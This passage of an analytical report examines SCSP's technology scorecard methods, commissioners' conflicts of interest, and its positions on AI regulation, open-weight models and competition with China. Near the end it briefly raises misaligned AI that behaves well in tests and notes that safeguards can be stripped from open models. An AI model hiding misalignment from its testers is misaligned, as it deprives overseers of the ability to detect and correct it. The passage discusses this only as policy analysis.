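To score a dimension, SCSP's analysts choose metrics that suit the technology and label each one high, medium or low in importance. They then collect data and give each country 1 to 5 points on every metric. They also judge which country the trend favors. Finally, they calculate each country's weighted average, Σ(weight × points) ÷ Σ(weights), and the country with the higher score leads in that dimension.

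The choice of weights can change which country leads. Suppose a dimension has two metrics, with a weight of 3 for high importance and 1 for low (SCSP's methodology paper does not give the actual weights). Country A gets 2 points on the important metric and 4 on the other, for a score of (3×2 + 1×4) ÷ 4 = 2.5. Country B gets 3 points on both and leads with 3. If the analysts swap the importance labels, A's score rises to 3.5 and A leads. SCSP concedes that this reliance on judgment makes the scores subjective. It tries to limit the problem by consulting several experts and scoring each metric against a written rubric.

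SCSP does not calculate an overall score, because that would require assumptions about how much each dimension matters. Its analysts look instead at how many dimensions a country leads and by how much. Counting dimensions still involves such an assumption, though, because it treats them as roughly equal. Someone who thinks software will decide the competition could accept all five results and still reject the word "decisive".

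National leverage is the weakest dimension. SCSP marks the United States down for lacking a national robotics strategy, then presents the low mark as a reason to adopt one. A strategy would improve the score even if it added no robots to factories. Industrial capacity and installations are much better evidence because they measure what China makes and uses. However, Demaitre reports that automation orders and the number of robots per worker have both risen in North America since 2024.

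The commission's preliminary report appeared on October 13, 2026. In announcing it, SCSP (2026) said that the United States was ahead in inventing robots but not on course to lead in "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines in the physical world. This matches the Scorecard's split between invention and production. SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) reports the same split in small modular nuclear reactors, with the United States leading in innovation and China in the capacity to build.

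The commission's four pillars also closely follow the memo, which had already called for a national strategy, worker training, national goals and support for American producers. Rasser said in April 2026, eleven months before the final report was due, that the recommendations would center on those pillars. The commission may still change the details, but its main job seems to be developing and building support for a policy SCSP had already chosen.

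### Who stands to gain?

The main criticism of this work is that the people giving the advice could profit from it. CNBC reported in October 2022 on the AI investments Schmidt made while he was advising the government. Fortune (2023) similarly noted that Schmidt had "skin in the game" after he opposed a pause in AI development on the grounds that it would only help China. Schmidt's government role during the period CNBC examined was at NSCAI, which Congress created, so a congressional mandate does not by itself prevent such conflicts of interest.

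Besides its co-chairs, the robotics commission has fourteen members, ten of whom work for companies or investment firms. Among their employers, FANUC America, Boston Dynamics, Path Robotics and Mytra make robots and could gain from tax credits for their customers and barriers to Chinese rivals. Nvidia and AMD sell the chips that run AI. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, now advises the venture capital firm a16z. Six months before the commission began, Casado and Neuberger (2025) warned in *America Cannot Lose the Robotics Race*, published on the firm's website, that China was "running away with" robotics. None of the fourteen members represents a trade union, although the commission is supposed to advise on retraining workers.

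Some of these companies also campaign for the same policies elsewhere. Path Robotics and Mytra are founding members of Robots for America, a coalition that wants robotics recognized as a pillar of US industrial policy. Coalition representatives appeared at the 2026 Expo. The senators have local interests too. Slotkin said the commission would boost robotics manufacturing in Michigan, where FANUC America announced a $90 million facility in the month of the launch.

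SCSP's best reply is the one Rasser gave Demaitre, that it pays for the commission itself, publishes the reports and lets congressional staff observe the proceedings. The members' employers therefore do not fund the commission directly, but SCSP does sell technology companies sponsorships and booths at the Expo, charging up to $50,500 for a large booth in 2027. Including industry also makes practical sense, because a company that installs robots knows why factories hesitate to buy them.

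Schmidt defends government spending on drones by arguing that a country with enough of them would be almost impossible to invade by land. He openly wants the money to go to companies at his own show, but when he makes this argument he does not say which of those companies, if any, he has invested in.

Many of the advisers have a financial interest in the advice, but the evidence does not show that this interest changed what SCSP recommended. The memo came out thirteen months before the commission began, so the commissioners did not dictate its main ideas in that role, though SCSP may have picked people who already agreed with those ideas. The commissioners' interests also differ. General Motors, which has a seat, would benefit from tax breaks on robots but could pay more for parts if Chinese ones disappeared from the market.

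The final report will be a better test of whether the commissioners are serving their own interests. That suspicion will weaken if they recommend something that would cost their employers money, such as paying for retraining or giving valuable data to the data foundry. SCSP could also publish the commissioners' relevant investments with the report so that readers could compare them with each recommendation.

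## How does SCSP weigh AI safety against speed and competition with China?

SCSP urges the government to move fast on AI, drones and robots, but it also wants rules. Since 2022 it has argued that safety and speed support each other, because people hesitate to use technology they distrust. This argument is convincing for harms that the public can see, but less so for faults hidden inside the models or for a race that neither side is willing to slow down.

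### Rules as a competitive advantage

*An American Approach to AI Governance*, the governance chapter of SCSP's 2022 report, describes two ways to get regulation wrong. If the government focuses only on reducing risk, investors put less money into new inventions and fewer organizations adopt them. If it lets companies "move fast and break things" where real harm is possible, people get hurt, the public turns against AI, and politicians respond with heavy-handed rules. Both mistakes leave the country with less useful AI than it could have had.

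SCSP proposes four principles for staying between these extremes:

1. Regulate by sector. The risks depend on where people use AI, so medical software and aircraft software need different rules.
2. Rely on existing regulators. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already know their industries, but they need AI specialists, training and equipment.
3. Focus on high-consequence uses. Regulators cannot supervise every use of AI, so they should concentrate on those that could cause major harm, such as widespread discrimination.
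4. Strengthen non-regulatory means. Public opinion, incentives and pressure from civil society can deal with less critical harms and adapt faster than law.

SCSP also wants a federal privacy law, limits on facial recognition short of a ban, and a way for people to appeal when a high-risk AI system harms them. Although the chapter favors light regulation, these measures would constrain companies and agencies.

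Still, SCSP is more specific about the harm from too much regulation than from too little. It calls the European Union's AI Act, then a draft, a gamble that might stifle innovation, and cites an estimate that a business could need $400,000 just to set up a quality management system. SCSP took that estimate from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which took it from a study the European Commission sponsored. The chapter's main text has no comparable figure for the damage that badly regulated AI might do.

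### What changed in 2023

SCSP's 2023 report on generative AI includes *Governance of Generative AI*, a memo to the president and Congress. In it, SCSP keeps the four principles but adds to the second, asking Congress to consider, over time, a central AI authority to handle problems that cut across sectors and fill gaps between regulators. A year earlier, SCSP had warned that a centralized regulator covering many different uses would create "a range of problems and inefficiencies". In June 2023, before the report, it wrote a separate memo on the options for a central AI authority.

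Generative AI probably explains the change. The same chatbot can give medical advice, write software and produce campaign advertisements, and no existing agency oversees all three. SCSP still wanted the existing agencies to act first, with the central authority as a long-term possibility.

SCSP was firmer about disclosure. It wanted Congress to require companies to provide information about their commercial models and training data. Online platforms would have to support a technical standard that identifies AI-generated content. SCSP's most urgent concern was fake images and audio in the 2024 elections.

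For high-consequence uses of AI, SCSP wanted a White House office to give all regulators the same tools for deciding which uses deserve attention. SCSP and Johns Hopkins University developed the idea into a framework in November 2023. Under the method outlined in the memo, a regulator identifies the types of benefit and harm a use could bring, then estimates how likely each is and how many people it would affect.

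In a hypothetical example, software checks X-ray images from 100,000 women a year for breast cancer. Of the 500 women who have cancer, it finds 440, while doctors alone would find 400. The benefit falls under the memo's category of "Physical Health", since 40 more women get early treatment. The harm falls under "Physical Injury", since 60 women still get a false all-clear and others may have needless biopsies. Both effects are serious and reach many people, so the FDA should treat the software as a high-consequence use. If a hospital also uses AI to write appointment reminders, a mistake might cause a wasted trip, and regulators can leave that use alone.

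SCSP would have regulators do this when they foresee a new use, when someone develops or proposes one, and after a system in use has had a large effect. In the first two cases, the numbers will often be guesses. A bigger weakness is that regulators would examine uses one at a time. A fault in a general-purpose model could appear in every product built on it, and each regulator would see only its own part of the problem.

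This weakness matters most for misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The memo mentions "algorithmic misalignment" only briefly, as a possible new risk "with which we are only beginning to grapple", and none of its five main recommendations addresses the problem. A central authority could handle misalignment, since it cuts across sectors, but SCSP does not list it among that authority's tasks.

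### Can the United States lead in AI and avoid an arms race?

In its 2023 report, SCSP wants the United States to lead in AI and to avoid a destabilizing arms race with China, two aims that are in tension.

SCSP's main proposal for managing AI risks internationally is a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. The forum would work to keep AI from criminals and terrorists, reduce serious social harms such as discrimination, and manage uses that violate another country's sovereignty, such as foreign influence campaigns. It would write common standards for national regulators to adopt without a treaty, and members would review one another's regulators. Countries outside the G20 could join if a company based there had used more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. Those companies would also get a vote,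 giving them a say in the standards that regulators apply to them.

SCSP sees cooperation with China partly as a way of competing with it. It gives two reasons for inviting China to the forum: rules that cover most of the world economy are harder to ignore, and China, if left out, might organize a rival group under rules that suit Beijing.

SCSP's precedent is the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on medical research and on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. But the agency mainly kept nuclear weapons from other countries and did not stop the superpowers from building thousands of their own. The precedent supports cooperation against terrorists and criminals, where Washington and Beijing have similar goals, but it gives little reason to expect restraint between the two rivals. None of the forum's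 three jobs is to limit military AI or how fast companies build more capable models.

SCSP's flywheel argument, that a small early lead in AI grows into lasting power, makes restraint even harder. A Chinese planner who believed it would have strong reason to hurry. The United States can therefore pursue both safety and competition with China where the danger comes from third parties, but the two aims conflict over how fast to build the most capable systems. This conflict matters more because by 2024 SCSP had added AGI to its list of technologies in which the country must lead.

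Schmidt has addressed the arms-race problem more directly in a personal proposal that is not SCSP policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, argues that a country trying to dominate others through superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, would risk sabotage by its rivals.

### What Americans think of the trade-off

In a 2025 survey by SCSP and the polling company Gallup, which Vigers and Lall describe in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent of American adults said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88 percent among Democrats and 79 percent among both Republicans and independents. The survey also found that 79 percent of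 adults thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, so most Americans share SCSP's goals of AI safety and a US lead in AI.

In the 2025 survey, 72 percent of respondents also said independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, while 48 percent said the government should and 37 percent said the companies should. SCSP's four principles do not require such tests, although its 2023 memo lists independent auditing as a non-regulatory means of governance.

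The 80 percent figure probably overstates how much people would give up for safety. Gallup's question mentioned slower development but not the possibility that another country would pull ahead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll that raised that possibility. In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether to slow down if the country might fall behind.

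Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half say the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center (2026) similarly found that 43 percent consider it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 percent supported outside standards.

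The next SCSP survey, Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026), is a rough test of the theory that trust speeds adoption. Gallup surveyed 3,152 adults online in June 2026, and SCSP published the results in September. AI use rose significantly in a year, and the share of adults who called themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI grew from 60 to 68 percent. Trust remained low and barely changed, while optimism about AI's effects on jobs, productivity and the economy fell.

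Adoption therefore grew without a matching rise in trust, which fits poorly with SCSP's 2022 argument. It does not refute the argument, because people might have used AI even more if they had trusted it, and a distrustful public may still demand strict rules later. In the 2025 survey, 46 percent of AI users trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 31 percent of all adults, but this could be because using AI leads people to trust it rather than the reverse.

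### Open models

SCSP's position on open (or open-weight) models seems to have shifted further than its position on regulation. It wrote in the 2023 memo that these models increase competition among American companies but also give AI capabilities to adversaries and "malign non-state actors". It expected to learn how serious the danger was as the models improved.

In October 2026 SCSP published *The Open Frontier: How America Wins the AI Diffusion Race*. Diffusion here means the spread of a technology to its users. *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, sponsored content from NewsUSA in November, describes a new memo in which SCSP argues that technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI by default. On this view, foreign users are a source of American strength, whereas the 2023 memo treated foreign use of open models mainly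 as a danger.

The global spread of Chinese models explains the new emphasis. According to USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for the congressional commission on China, the best American models were still slightly ahead in March 2026, but low prices and permissive licenses were spreading Chinese ones around the world. The paper warns that American companies could lose both the global user base and the power to set technical standards. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, also suggests that America's strategy of relying on the most advanced models may be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

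How long a technical lead lasts also matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* argues that if AI progresses quickly and is easy to copy, an advantage in computing power is temporary and success depends on putting the technology to use. If progress is slower and bottlenecks persist, control of chips and data centers matters more. A four-month gap fits the first case better, which supports SCSP's interest in diffusion.

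The danger SCSP described in 2023 has since grown. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. It reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Criminals can therefore get an open model capable of hacking sooner after a comparable closed model appears.

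Both of those models come from Chinese companies, so restricting American open models would do little to keep such abilities from China or from anyone else who can download them. That weakens the case SCSP made in 2023 for worrying about American releases. But the releases still aren't safe, because anyone can modify an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, and its developer can't recall the copies. If the United States tries to win users by releasing stronger open models sooner than China does, it will also supply the people SCSP was worried about.

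### Is competition with China a race at all?

Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, argues in the Foreign Affairs essay *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that it is misleading to imagine a race with one finish line and one winner, because the United States and China are following different paths to leadership in AI. He is criticizing the Trump administration's 2025 plan, "Winning the AI Race", not SCSP.

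The criticism fits only part of SCSP's work. SCSP rates the two countries separately in each technology, but it also treats the years up to 2030 as decisive, which resembles a finish line. SCSP can reply that early choices of networks and platforms are hard to reverse, so a period can be decisive even if the competition continues after it. This defense is reasonable for telecommunications equipment, which stays in place for years, but weaker for AI models, because a company can often switch to a better or cheaper one with little trouble.

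Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) criticizes Western leaders in general for trying to build the biggest and smartest models. According to the article, power depends more on using AI throughout the economy and earning public trust, and China may already be years ahead in this. SCSP would agree with much of this argument, since it linked trust to adoption in 2022. A Fortune commentary (2026) goes further, recommending that American labs cooperate with leading Chinese labs on safety instead of running a "trillion-dollar zero-sum race". SCSP's proposed forum would have brought Chinese officials and companies into talks about AI risk, but was not meant to end the competition.

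A serious objection to racing is that it can weaken safety testing. Testing takes time, so a developer that fears coming second has a reason to cut it short. Its rival has the same reason, so both may release systems with less testing than they would otherwise have done. Ortutay and Sanders report that in 2026 even the leaders of some frontier AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. Trump objected that China would gain an advantage, and Schmidt had made a similar objection to a pause in 2023.

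SCSP's best reply is that a country that wants to win has to make its AI safe, because unsafe products provoke a public backlash. It adds that if the United States slowed down alone, China could catch up and have more influence over the rules that other countries adopt.

The need for public trust gives companies a reason to prevent harms that people notice, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice. But it gives them little reason to look for rare faults, or for misalignment in a model that behaves well in tests, because neither would cause a backlash until the damage was done.

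The second part depends on how long the American lead is and how long proper testing would take. Epoch AI's four-month gap is between open and closed models, so it is only a rough guide to the gap between China and the United States. If the American lead is also about four months, a few more weeks of testing would use up only part of it. SCSP could answer that AI-assisted research would turn even a few weeks' delay now into a long one later. To support that, it would need to measure how quickly a lead grows, which the research it cited in 2023 did not do.
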